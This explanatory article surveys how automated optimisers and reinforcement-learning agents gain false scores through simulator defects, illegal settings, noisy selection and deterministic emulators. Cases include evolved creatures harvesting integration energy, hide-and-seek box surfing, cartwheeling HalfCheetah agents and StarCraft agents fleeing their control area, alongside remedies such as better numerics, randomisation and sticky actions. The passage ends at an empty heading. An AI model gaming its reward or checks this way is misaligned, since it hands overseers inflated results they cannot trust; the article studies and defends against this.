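# How automated optimisers exploit simulator quirks and incomparable configurations, and how environment design limits it

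## How a search can score well without improving anything

Automated optimisation uses a program to find better designs, settings or behaviours by trial and error. Engineers use it to lay out chips, tune databases, speed up code and train robot controllers in simulation. The program proposes a candidate, an evaluator runs and scores it, and the program bases its next proposals on the candidates that scored well. This loop may repeat a few dozen times or several million. The term *optimiser* covers any such loop, including reinforcement learning (in which an agent learns to collect a numerical reward), evolutionary search, parameter tuning, and a language-model agent that edits a program and reads the new benchmark figure.

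The optimiser's *environment* is everything it acts on and everything that goes into its score. That includes the simulator, the settings it may change, the workload, the scoring code, the budget of time or computing power, and the *baseline*, the reference design against which gains are measured. The designer usually cares about something outside the environment, such as how a chip runs once manufactured or how a database performs under difficult conditions. The score stands in for these results and is the only feedback the optimiser gets, so it can't distinguish an improvement in the design from a scoring error that raises the score by the same amount.

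### Three sources of false gain

A *simulator defect* is a difference between the simulator and the system it represents that a candidate can exploit to raise its score. For example, a route planner's map might still show a bridge that closed last year. The error is harmless for most journeys, but when the bridge would save time, the planner compares hundreds of routes and returns the one that crosses it because the map is wrong. In one engineering case, a cache policy scored well while memory writes went missing.

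An *illegal setting* is a parameter value or design that the evaluator accepts even though it cannot be built, breaks the rules of the task, or gives up a property the user needs. For example, a spreadsheet solver that minimises a household's monthly spending will set home insurance to zero unless that cell is locked. The total is correct, but the household would never agree to go without insurance.

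The remaining source is an *unlike-for-like comparison*, in which the candidate and baseline differ in something other than the design under test. A driver who measures the new car's fuel use on the motorway and the old car's in city traffic will find a saving, but some of it will be due to the driving conditions. In computing, differences in numerical precision, time budget, random seed or workload can likewise account for part of a measured improvement.

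A candidate whose score comes from any of these is an *exploit*. The term does not imply intent, since a random search can produce one.

### The optimiser's curse

Selection inflates scores even when the environment has no defect. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the true value of the option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate on average, even when each estimate taken alone is unbiased. In the paper's smallest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and each is estimated with normally distributed noise of standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, entirely because of noise. Real differences between the options weaken the effect, though by less than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation, which raised the average shortfall from 0.22 to 0.54 for options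 one unit apart. At three units apart, the shortfall is 0.07.

The bias grows with the number of candidates tried. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares methods for computing the average of the largest of *n* normal draws, and its formulas give about 3.2 standard deviations for *n* = 1,000. Suppose a timing benchmark has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1%, and a search tries 1,000 candidates that are exactly as fast as the baseline. On average, the winner will appear about 3.2% faster.

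Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in a working loop. Language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test items. The comparison was a *held-out evaluation*, that is, a re-scoring on material the search never saw, here 600 further items. When the loop selected on 16 items, its final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points; with 256 items the excess was 1 to 5 points. For the best of *K* candidates scored on fresh items, their model puts the average overstatement at

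(1 − *h*²) · σ · κ

where σ is the spread of the measured scores within one round, κ is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws (1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for sixteen), and *h*² is the share of the spread that comes from real differences in quality. If the candidates differ only by luck, *h*² is zero and the whole lead of the winner is false. If the measurement has no noise, *h*² is one and the overstatement vanishes.

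Repeating the search can also lower performance. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of the proposals in Hu and Tang's instrumented runs improved on the instruction they would have replaced. When most proposals are harmful, a rule that keeps any change with a better score will accept some harmful ones because of noise. If a proposal's true effect is one standard deviation of the noise below zero and the loop accepts it, its measured gain overstates the true effect by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. In the model, performance can therefore fall steadily even though every accepted change shows a measured gain. The experimental support is weaker, since this decline appeared in the exploratory runs but not in the pre-registered ones.

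Quick, approximate scoring makes the curse worse. Many searches replace a slow simulator with a learned predictor, called a *surrogate model*, or cut the test short. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compared five ways of generating candidates for training image classifiers, with selection after one pass over the data and a final check after twenty. On one dataset, the early scores predicted the final ones well (a correlation of 0.76), and the five methods ranked in nearly the same order both times. On another, the correlation was about zero, and brute-force search had the highest average selection score but the lowest average final result. The paper attributes this to picking the top of thousands of noisy scores, which selects the candidates that the one-pass test overrates most. With only five methods in each setting, it presents the reversal as a descriptive result, not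 a statistical test.

### Rare defects

Noise affects every candidate a little, but a defect may affect only one in a thousand, so a small trial by hand would probably miss it. If each candidate independently has a 0.001 chance of triggering the defect, the probability that a search of *n* candidates triggers it at least once is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 63% for 1,000 candidates and above 99% for 5,000.

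| Candidates tried | Average excess of the best score when all are equally good (standard deviations of the noise) | Chance of meeting a 1-in-1,000 defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 3.7 | 99% |

Between the first row and the last, the contribution of noise rises about two and a half times, while encountering the defect goes from unlikely to almost certain. An engineer who tries ten designs can reasonably ignore the defect, but not one who uses a script to try 5,000.

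Once a search finds the defect, selection keeps it. Suppose the real improvements within reach are worth about 1% and the defect adds 4% to the score. Then the one candidate in the batch that exploits the defect ranks first, and in an iterative search its variants fill the next batch. More precise measurement only makes the defect more likely to win. With noise of one percentage point, the luckiest of 1,000 candidates without the defect scores about 4.2% and may still beat it. If the noise is cut to a tenth of a point, the best of those scores falls to about 1.3%, and the defect wins every time.

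These figures are idealised, because real proposals are not independent. A search that starts far from the defect may never reach it, but if partly triggering the defect raises the score a little, the search will move towards it. The rate of one in 1,000 is also an assumption. Field data on such rates are scarce, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) offers a reason. It collects first-hand accounts from researchers who run artificial evolution, including cases in which algorithms exposed unrecognised bugs in their creators' code, and it observes that such episodes are seldom published because researchers fix the bug, refocus the experiment and move on.

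### What a second run can and cannot reveal

When noise has inflated the winner's score, running it again with new random seeds or on new test items removes the lucky part on average. The seeds or items have to be new, because a deterministic program scored again on the same 16 items will return the same lucky score.

A simulator defect produces the same error on every run, whatever the seed, so repeated runs shrink the error bars around the wrong value. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimiser's curse, a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate back towards prior expectation, doesn't correct this error either. The usual form of the adjustment pulls harder when measurements are noisier, and a deterministic simulator has no noise, so a 4% gain from a defect would remain. Illegal settings and most unlike-for-like comparisons also produce the same error on every run. The exception is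 a comparison with a baseline that ran only once, on an unlucky seed. That error is noise, and running both sides several times will reveal it.

Some errors lie in between, fixed within one simulator but different from one simulator to the next. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, treated a robot simulator's masses, friction coefficients and delays as guesses, drew *n* versions of the simulator from the range of plausible guesses, and optimised the average score across them. They define the "simulation optimization bias" as

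E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0

where θ stands for the controller's parameters, ξ for one draw of the physical constants and Ĵₙ for the average score over the *n* sampled simulators. The first term is what the optimiser expects to report and the second is the best that any controller can really do over the whole range. The difference is never negative, even if the guesses are right on average, because the maximum is free to follow the errors of the particular sample. More sampled simulators shrink it. But the formula covers only errors that vary from draw to draw. If all *n* simulators let a foot sink through the floor, the average lets it sink too.

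A similar problem arises when the same learned model is used both to choose a policy and to estimate its benefit. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026), a study of algorithms that match refugees to places, describes this as a popular way to estimate a policy's benefit, but one that produces unwarranted optimism. Querying the same model again returns the same inflated estimate. Searches over hardware designs also exploit learned models in this way.

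### Specification gaming and hackable rewards

AI safety researchers use the broader term "specification gaming" for this kind of behaviour. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red block over. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, alongside the reward, so their definition also covers exploiting simulator bugs. They attribute these bugs to a false assumption about the world that the designer may never have noticed making.

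Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea exact. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the total rewards that policy π earns on average under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies and a given environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

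A stand-in reward, or *proxy*, is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while having a lower true value. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2).

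The condition is hard to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may choose their actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Any finite set of policies allows some less trivial unhackable pair, so restricting what an optimiser may propose can change whether a pair is hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but particularly strict, since the rewards count as hackable if they rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders. Whether a search would ever reach those two policies is a separate question, which depends partly on how rare such defects are.

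The definition also holds the environment fixed and varies only the reward. But a simulator defect is an error in the environment, so the simulated physics can be wrong even when the reward is sensible. The inequality still applies if J₁ is the score in the simulator and J₂ is the score on the real system. The proofs do not carry over automatically, because they rely on both rewards being summed over the same visits to the same states.

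Two policies can score almost the same even when only one does the task. For a toy experiment in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a five-by-five room with four dirty cells and a sensor that counts cells not visibly dirty. Across 20 layouts, a hand-written policy that covered dirt with a rug averaged 24.0 on the sensor but disposed of none, while one that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 units on average. An agent trained on the sensor's count in a single layout ended with a score of 23 and no dirt in the bin.

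A badly chosen goal is a different fault from a broken environment. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a boat-racing agent circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets and outscored human players by 20% on average without finishing the course. The game awarded points exactly as its rules specified. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of 26 such episodes, Dharna, Lu and colleagues note that a flawed reward usually calls for a new reward, whereas an escape from the intended environment calls for fixing a bug or enforcing an unwritten constraint. They also call the boundary between the two fuzzy, because reward and environment jointly define the task. For example, the boat would probably not have circled if the targets had not reappeared.

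### When a surprising result is genuine

Strangeness is poor evidence that a solution is an exploit. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, broke the game's conventions with a move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. David Silver of DeepMind said in an interview, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move, now known as Move 37, helped AlphaGo win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place it at one end of a spectrum and the flipped block at the other, and say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

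A workable test for engineering searches, at least in principle, is whether a solution keeps its gain on the real system and under the rules. Move 37 passes easily because a Go program trains on the same game it will play, and the rules are complete. Neither is true of a chip or a robot, and "the real system" has to include the conditions of use. Skalse and colleagues mention an evolved circuit that worked on real hardware only while there were computers nearby, because it picked up radio signals from their oscillators instead of building an oscillator of its own.

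## Simulated bodies that exploit the physics engine

A physics engine is a program that computes how simulated bodies move under gravity, motor forces and collisions. Researchers use physics engines to train robot controllers because a simulated robot can fall repeatedly without breaking. Real motion is continuous, but an engine computes it in discrete time steps, typically a few milliseconds long. At each step it adds up the forces on every body, updates velocities and positions, and checks for bodies that now overlap. Errors in the update or in the handling of overlaps can create energy that no motor supplied. A controller rewarded for speed or height can use that energy to increase its score.

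### How a time step creates energy

The simplest update rule, the explicit Euler method, takes the velocity and force at the start of a step and holds them constant until the end. Consider a weight on a spring with position *x*, velocity *v* and angular frequency *w* (2π times the number of oscillations per second). One step of length *h* gives

x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hw²x

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + w²x²). Substituting the new values, the cross terms cancel and leave

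E′ = ½[(v − hw²x)² + w²(x + hv)²] = (1 + (wh)²) · E

A real frictionless spring keeps its energy constant, but the simulation multiplies it by 1 + (*wh*)² at every step, wherever the weight is in its swing. With *w* = 10 and *h* = 0.01 seconds, the energy grows by 1% per step and reaches about 2.7 times its initial value after 100 steps (one simulated second).

| Angular frequency *w* | Energy growth in one second, *h* = 0.01 | *h* = 0.005 | *h* = 0.001 |
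|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 times | 1.005 times | 1.001 times |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| 50 | 4.9 billion times | 180,000 times | 12 times |

A controller can use up the surplus energy as it appears, before it grows a billionfold and wrecks the simulation. Suppose a limb holds 1 joule and swings at *w* = 10 with *h* = 0.01. The error adds 0.01 joules per step, or 1 joule per second. If the limb pushes against water and loses energy at the same rate, its swing stays steady and the body receives 1 watt of thrust that no muscle produced. At *w* = 50, the same limb supplies 25 watts.

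Drag can hide the error from a designer who tests the simulator only with ordinary movements. If a drag force of *cv* per unit of mass slows the weight, its energy is multiplied by an average of 1 − *ch* + (*wh*)² per step. With *c* = 4 and *h* = 0.01, a swing at *w* = 10 loses 3% of its energy per step and dies away, while a swing at *w* = 30 gains 5%. The change from loss to gain occurs at *w* = 20.

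Collisions create false energy in a similar way. An engine that checks for contact once per step lets a foot sink into the floor before it reacts. A foot falling at 3 metres per second can be up to 3 cm deep after a step of 0.01 seconds. Suppose the foot has a mass of 1 kg and the engine treats the floor as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre. The foot arrives with 4.5 joules of kinetic energy. At a depth of 3 cm, the spring holds another 4.5 joules, although the foot lost no energy compressing it. If the spring returns it all, the foot leaves with twice the energy it brought. A step of 0.001 seconds limits the depth to 3 mm and the false energy to 1% of the foot's kinetic energy. Most landings would be shallower than the maximum, but a controller can learn to time its steps to reach it.

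### Creatures that evolved in faulty physics

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes both kinds of error. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. In his swimming experiments, the simulator used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors at high speed. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When Sims selected for jumping, creatures evolved to knock two of their own corners together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. After he patched these faults, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

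Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable, so a robot's size affected how accurately it was simulated. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between the long steps, the engine pushed them out again, and the robots vibrated quickly across the floor. Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated.

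Optimisers also exploit defects unrelated to energy. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. Feldt had expected the problem to be hard, so he checked the evolutionary algorithm for bugs, found none, and turned to the simulator. The evolved controllers applied forces too large for the computer's number format, so the stored value sometimes rolled over to zero and the simulator scored a crushing force as zero force. In the video game NERO, robots that were supposed to walk around walls evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up the walls, because of a little-known bug in the commercial game engine.

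An odd-looking gait can arise even when the physics engine works correctly. Sims also selected creatures for average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and they evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, sometimes with a somersault to carry them further. A real tower would fall the same way. The trial was at fault because it let creatures start with potential energy from their height and counted the fall as locomotion. Sims left time at the start of each trial for that energy to dissipate before he measured movement.

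### Hide-and-seek

Agents trained by reinforcement learning on a much larger scale found similar gaps. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. The hiders scored +1 at each time step when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. For the first 40% of a game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored.

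At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games the hiders were building shelters from boxes, and after another 75 million the seekers were using ramps to climb in. Ten million games later the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, but by a total of 380 million games the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, grab it and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

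The riding, known as box surfing, works because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the environment allows this even when the agent is not touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box and grips it can therefore move itself and the box together. In the real world, a person standing on a crate cannot pull it forward by gripping it, because their feet push back on the crate as hard as their hands pull. Box surfing does not depend on integration error, so shorter time steps would not have stopped it.

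An earlier exploit worked without any error in the physics. Dharna and colleagues, drawing on OpenAI's post about the project and on the researcher Jeff Clune, report that the first versions of the arena had no boundary, so hiders grabbed a wall, held it between themselves and the seekers, and ran backwards forever. By their account, the hiders always won. Packt Hub's summary of the same post describes the behaviour as rare and the object as a box, so the exploit's frequency is uncertain. The OpenAI team added walls around the arena and a penalty for leaving it. In the published version, agents lose 10 points if they stray too far outside a square 18 metres wide.

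In OpenAI's hide-and-seek environment, hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle where the contact physics let it pass through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upwards. OpenAI wrote in its post that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

Baker and colleagues closed the arena but left surfing in the published environment, where it counts as the fifth of six strategies. Their discussion also lists it among "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should avoid. The hiders learned to counter surfing by locking every box, but this only partly worked. Their reward kept falling afterwards, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

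None of this would have been apparent from the score alone, because when two learning teams compete, a flat reward may mean that both have stopped improving or that both are improving equally fast. The researchers therefore also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many ended up locked, but box surfing produced only a slight rise in box movement. Jakob Foerster described a similar case to Dharna and colleagues, in which a team was training agents for battles in the game StarCraft II. Rewards rose and training seemed to be going well until the researchers watched the games and saw the agents running out of the area in which the learning program had control. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently for them. The team fixed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene.

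### A cheetah that cartwheels

In hide-and-seek the optimiser was the learning algorithm. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, added a second optimiser. Their agent used PETS, an existing method that learns to predict how a body will respond to its actions and uses those predictions to plan ahead. PETS has many hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate and the length of the plan, which experts normally choose by hand. Zhang and colleagues chose them with several automatic methods, including population-based training, which runs many agents side by side, periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best, and slightly alters the copied settings.

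On HalfCheetah, a MuJoCo task in which a two-legged body must run right as fast as possible, some tuned agents learned to cartwheel instead, which let them build up far more speed than running. The five best agents reached an average return of around 50,000, and tuning improved final returns about tenfold over the expert's settings. In some runs, the agent moved so fast that the simulator failed with a numerical overflow. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a bug that lets the forward speed grow towards infinity.

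Whether agents learned to exploit the simulator by cartwheeling depended on how the tuner treated failure. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, explain that a stumble can turn into a cartwheel, which the agent can then repeat in a chain. One version of population-based training returned agents to an earlier checkpoint whenever their performance dropped sharply. When this version tuned the planner's settings, it removed the stumbling agents before they could learn to cartwheel, and most finished with a score of around 10,000 from fast running. This accidentally protected the search from the exploit, but it would presumably also block a genuine improvement that begins with a stumble.

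It is hard to tell how much of the tenfold gain is real. A cartwheel is physically possible, and some of the extra speed might survive in a better simulator, but an unbounded speed would not. On Hopper, a one-legged task with no reported breakdown, automatic tuning improved returns by 1.5 to 2 times, which is better evidence for the value of tuning. Lambert and colleagues take the HalfCheetah result as a sign that existing agents have unexplored potential. They also warn that the field now treats this benchmark as a substitute for real-world performance, which leaves the field's progress open to gaming.

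When Zhang and colleagues replayed the best settings with five random seeds, the evaluation on HalfCheetah ran into the overflow again. This happened even though the settings that varied during training did not carry over reliably from one run to another.

PETS searches for actions inside a learned model, whose errors it could exploit. It corrects many of those errors by regularly trying its plans in MuJoCo and retraining the model on the results, but the model then learns MuJoCo's own errors as if they were correct. A controller trained only inside a learned model gets no such correction. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The controller learned to move in a way that stopped the imitation's monsters from shooting fireballs and even extinguished fireballs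 that had begun to form, which no movement can do in the real game.

### Patches and better numerics

Most of these teams responded by patching the defect they had just seen. This takes little effort and is precise, but each patch covers only one fault. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, which they scored with a well-vetted model of the forces. The search placed every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, and the next search produced very low energies by violating another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

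Shorter time steps reduce a whole class of errors at once. In the spring example, the false growth over a fixed period depends on roughly *w*²*h*, so a step ten times shorter cuts the growth rate by a factor of ten but requires ten times as many steps. An engineer can avoid most of the extra computation by searching with the long step and re-running only the winners with a short one. A swimmer that relies on integration error for its speed will slow down in the second run. A legitimate gait may also stumble in a different place, because contacts are sensitive to small changes, so average speed over many runs is a fairer comparison than a single path.

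A better update rule can remove the drift without shorter steps. The semi-implicit Euler method computes the new velocity first and uses it to move the body:

v′ = v − hw²x

x′ = x + hv′

For the spring, this method keeps the quantity v² + w²x² − hw²xv exactly constant. As long as *wh* stays below 2, the energy oscillates (by about 5% either way when *wh* = 0.1) but does not grow. A fully implicit method, which uses the force and velocity at the end of the step, divides the energy by 1 + (*wh*)² at each step. This loss is also an error, and although it doesn't help a creature that needs speed, a braking controller could exploit it because the simulator would do part of the braking.

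None of these numerical changes would have kept Feldt's force within the number format or made a box surfer stand on the ground.

### Penalties and rules that end a trial

The designer can instead leave the engine alone and penalise what a real body could not do, such as accelerating beyond a set limit or gaining more energy than its motors supplied. An energy check would catch the twitching swimmers but miss box surfing, because the agent's own force does supply the energy. Preventing box surfing would need a specific rule that agents cannot apply force to themselves unless they are touching the ground.

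A penalty also has to exceed the reward from the exploit. A hide-and-seek game lasts 240 time steps, of which 144 count for the score, so a team that stays hidden throughout collects 144 points. A penalty of 10 makes running away a losing strategy if it applies at every step outside the boundary, but not if it applies only once. The optimiser can also settle just below any fixed limit.

A search could avoid that trade-off by discarding every run in which MuJoCo logs a warning about an invalid or very large acceleration. But this check would miss a simulated cheetah that cartwheels far too fast but whose values have not yet overflowed.

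Rules that end a trial early can also hide a fault. Many walking tasks stop when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, mainly to save time and make learning more stable. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed this rule while searching for as many different gaits as possible. Dharna and colleagues recount that the simulated humanoid fell over at once and learned to glide along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly ever touching the ground. A designer who needs an upright robot should keep the rule, but it also excludes any useful gait that holds the torso below the limit.

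### Noise and domain randomisation

When a designer knows that part of a simulator is inaccurate but cannot fix it, adding noise to that part can stop a controller from relying on it. Nick Jakobi developed this approach for evolved robot controllers in the 1990s. He worked with Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey to evolve controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in simulations with different noise levels, then ran them on the real robot. The robot's behaviour matched the simulation best when the simulated noise was realistic. Jakobi later proposed that simulators should vary their unreliable features at random from trial to trial, so that evolved controllers could not rely on them.

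Adding noise to the positions of simulated bodies discourages an exploit by lowering its average score. Suppose a trick gains 10 points when two simulated corners meet exactly and loses 2 when they miss. If it succeeds every time, selection will keep it. If noise reduces its success rate to one in ten, the trick loses 0.8 points on average and selection will tend to remove it.

Domain randomisation varies physical constants, such as friction, between simulations. Muratore and colleagues used it by averaging a controller's scores over many sampled simulators. A strategy that works only at one particular friction will then do badly on average, but the controller can still overfit to the sampled simulators, which causes what they call simulation optimisation bias.

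They turned this bias into a stopping rule. Computing it exactly would require the best possible controller, which nobody has, so their algorithm estimates it. The algorithm trains a candidate on one set of sampled simulators and reference controllers on other sets, then compares them on the references' simulators. If the references perform much better, this suggests that the candidate has fitted its own sample too closely, and the algorithm trains again with more simulators. It stops when an upper confidence bound on the performance gap falls below a chosen threshold. In tests on a ball-balancing plate and a pole on a moving cart, the resulting controllers ran on the real hardware without further training.

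Randomisation takes more computing time, because each candidate has to run in many simulators, and it also lowers performance. Suppose a controller scores 100 minus the squared distance between its setting and the ideal setting for the real robot. A designer who knew the ideal would score 100. If the designer knows only that the ideal lies in a range 6 units wide, with every value equally likely, the best choice is the middle of the range, which scores 97 on average. If the range is 12 units wide, the average falls to 88. Too wide a range produces a cautious controller, but narrowing it too much may exclude the real robot.

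Randomisation can even enlarge an error that all the sampled simulators share. If the spring's angular frequency ranges from 5 to 15 and the time step stays at 0.01 seconds, explicit Euler multiplies the energy by between 1.3 and 9.3 each second. A twitching swimmer would gain energy in every version, and the average growth would be higher than at a fixed frequency of 10. The hide-and-seek agents also trained in randomised games, with varying rooms, team sizes and boxes, but the rule that let them push themselves in mid-air stayed the same. When Baker and colleagues reduced this variety, fewer of the six strategies appeared, so broad training had helped the agents to reach box surfing.

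A second engine with different integration and contact code can expose such errors, unless both engines share them. Testing on the real robot is stricter. Nathan Lambert, one of Zhang's co-authors, argues in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* that the difference between simulation and reality prevents some of the most exploitative behaviours, because physical machines respond far more slowly than software. A cartwheel that needs unlimited speed will fail on a real machine, but by then the search has already used its allotted computation on it. Lambert expects less protection in digital systems, where an agent can train in the same environment where it later acts.

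## Atari agents, predictable emulators and scores kept under different rules

Atari agents train and earn their scores in the same software. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) lets agents play games written for the Atari 2600 console. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* as a test of general ability, with hundreds of varied games that nobody had designed for AI research. The agent sees the screen, chooses among up to 18 combinations of joystick and fire button, and receives points as reward.

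### Games that always play out the same way

The original console had no source of randomness, so Stella, the emulator inside ALE, is deterministic in almost every game. The same state and action always lead to the same next state. Resetting the console could leave different values in its timers and memory, but ALE included code that gave every game a single starting state. A sequence of joystick moves that scored 5,000 points once would score 5,000 every time, even for an agent that received no input from the screen.

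Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe an algorithm built to exploit this, which they call the Brute. It stores all the games it has played as a tree. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node stands for the whole history of actions and screens that led to it. When a game ends, the Brute works back from the last node to the root and updates the value *q* of each action on the way:

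q(h, a) = r + γ · max q(h′, b)

Here *h* is the history so far, *a* the action, *r* the resulting reward, *h*′ the resulting history and *b* any action available next. The factor γ discounts later rewards. The Brute gives untried actions a value of minus infinity. Because the game is deterministic, one trial of an action reveals its exact result, and the algorithm can always repeat the best path in its tree without ever learning what an enemy looks like or how to avoid one. In the next game it follows that path, occasionally taking a random action in case another path brings a higher reward.

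Under an earlier protocol, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues then compared it with two learning agents in five games. One was DQN, DeepMind's neural network that estimates the future reward of each action from recent screens. The other, Sarsa, learned from hand-designed features of the screen. After 50 million frames of play, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, less than half as much in Seaquest and almost nothing in Freeway.

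A high ALE score was therefore weak evidence that an agent could respond to what it saw. The emulator imitated the console faithfully, but the benchmark was supposed to represent situations where a player can't repeat its inputs with timing exact to a sixtieth of a second.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions, which adds randomness to the controls without changing the game. If an agent has been pressing left and now presses right, the emulator moves right at the next frame with probability 0.75. With probability 0.25, it repeats the last action it executed, which was left. The emulator draws again at every frame, so if the agent keeps pressing right, the move soon takes effect. If the agent chooses another action before then, the emulator considers only the latest choice.

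The probability that the old action lasts for exactly *k* extra frames is 0.25ᵏ × 0.75, so the average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. The published formula mistakenly swaps the two probabilities, which would give an average delay of three frames. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the current ALE documentation, 0.25 was the highest value at which human play-testers noticed no lag.

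These small delays ruin a memorised sequence. Only changes of action can go wrong, because repeating an action does no harm when the agent wanted the same action again. A sequence with *n* changes runs exactly as planned with probability 0.75ⁿ, which is 5.6% for 10 changes, 0.3% for 20 and less than one in a million for 50. A player who changes action once a second makes about 300 changes in a five-minute game, so the probability of an exact replay is about 3 in 10³⁸.

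A late move doesn't always lose points, so scores can fall more slowly than these probabilities. But the Brute performs badly even after harmless delays, because a single changed screen puts it on a different branch of its tree, possibly one it has never visited. An agent that reads the screen can continue from wherever the delay leaves it.

The table gives the scores of all three methods with and without sticky actions. Its last column is the score of an agent that acts at random, as measured by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*

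| Game | Brute, without → with | DQN, without → with | Sarsa, without → with | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 3,501 → 3,123 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 269 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 4,687 → 4,552 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 414 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.2 → 31.6 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 0.0 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,397 → 1,431 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 88 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 673 → 687 | 723 → 583 | 136 |

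With sticky actions, the Brute did about as well as random play in all five games. The comparison is approximate because the two papers may not have used identical conditions, but it suggests that almost nothing the Brute had stored was useful once the timing varied. DQN's scores changed by at most 11%. Sarsa's fell by up to 19%, although Machado and colleagues judged that only the Brute did substantially worse.

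Many researchers had instead randomised the start of the game, usually by making the agent wait for up to 30 steps. This leaves the rest of the game deterministic, so an agent that memorises moves needs only one good sequence for each of the 31 possible starts. In Freeway, waiting has no effect. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones adds chance throughout the game, but it can also harm an agent that plays well. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, a single random hop over the edge loses a life. With sticky actions, an agent about to land on an edge can release the joystick early, and the old action will probably have stopped by the time it lands.

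### The Q\*bert bug

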